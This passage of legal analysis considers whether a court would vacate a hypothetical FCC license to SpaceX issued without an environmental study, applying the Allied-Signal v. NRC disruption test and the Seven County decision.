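The court would also have to decide what happens to the license in the meantime. Under *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit considers how serious the agency's mistake was and how much disruption canceling the decision would cause. *Seven County* makes cancellation less likely when the only problem is a flawed study, but here the FCC did no study. The disruption would be small if SpaceX had not yet launched any satellites. If 100,000 were already in orbit, the court would probably let them keep operating while the FCC reconsidered, since SpaceX needs a backup radio link to steer them when the lasers fail.
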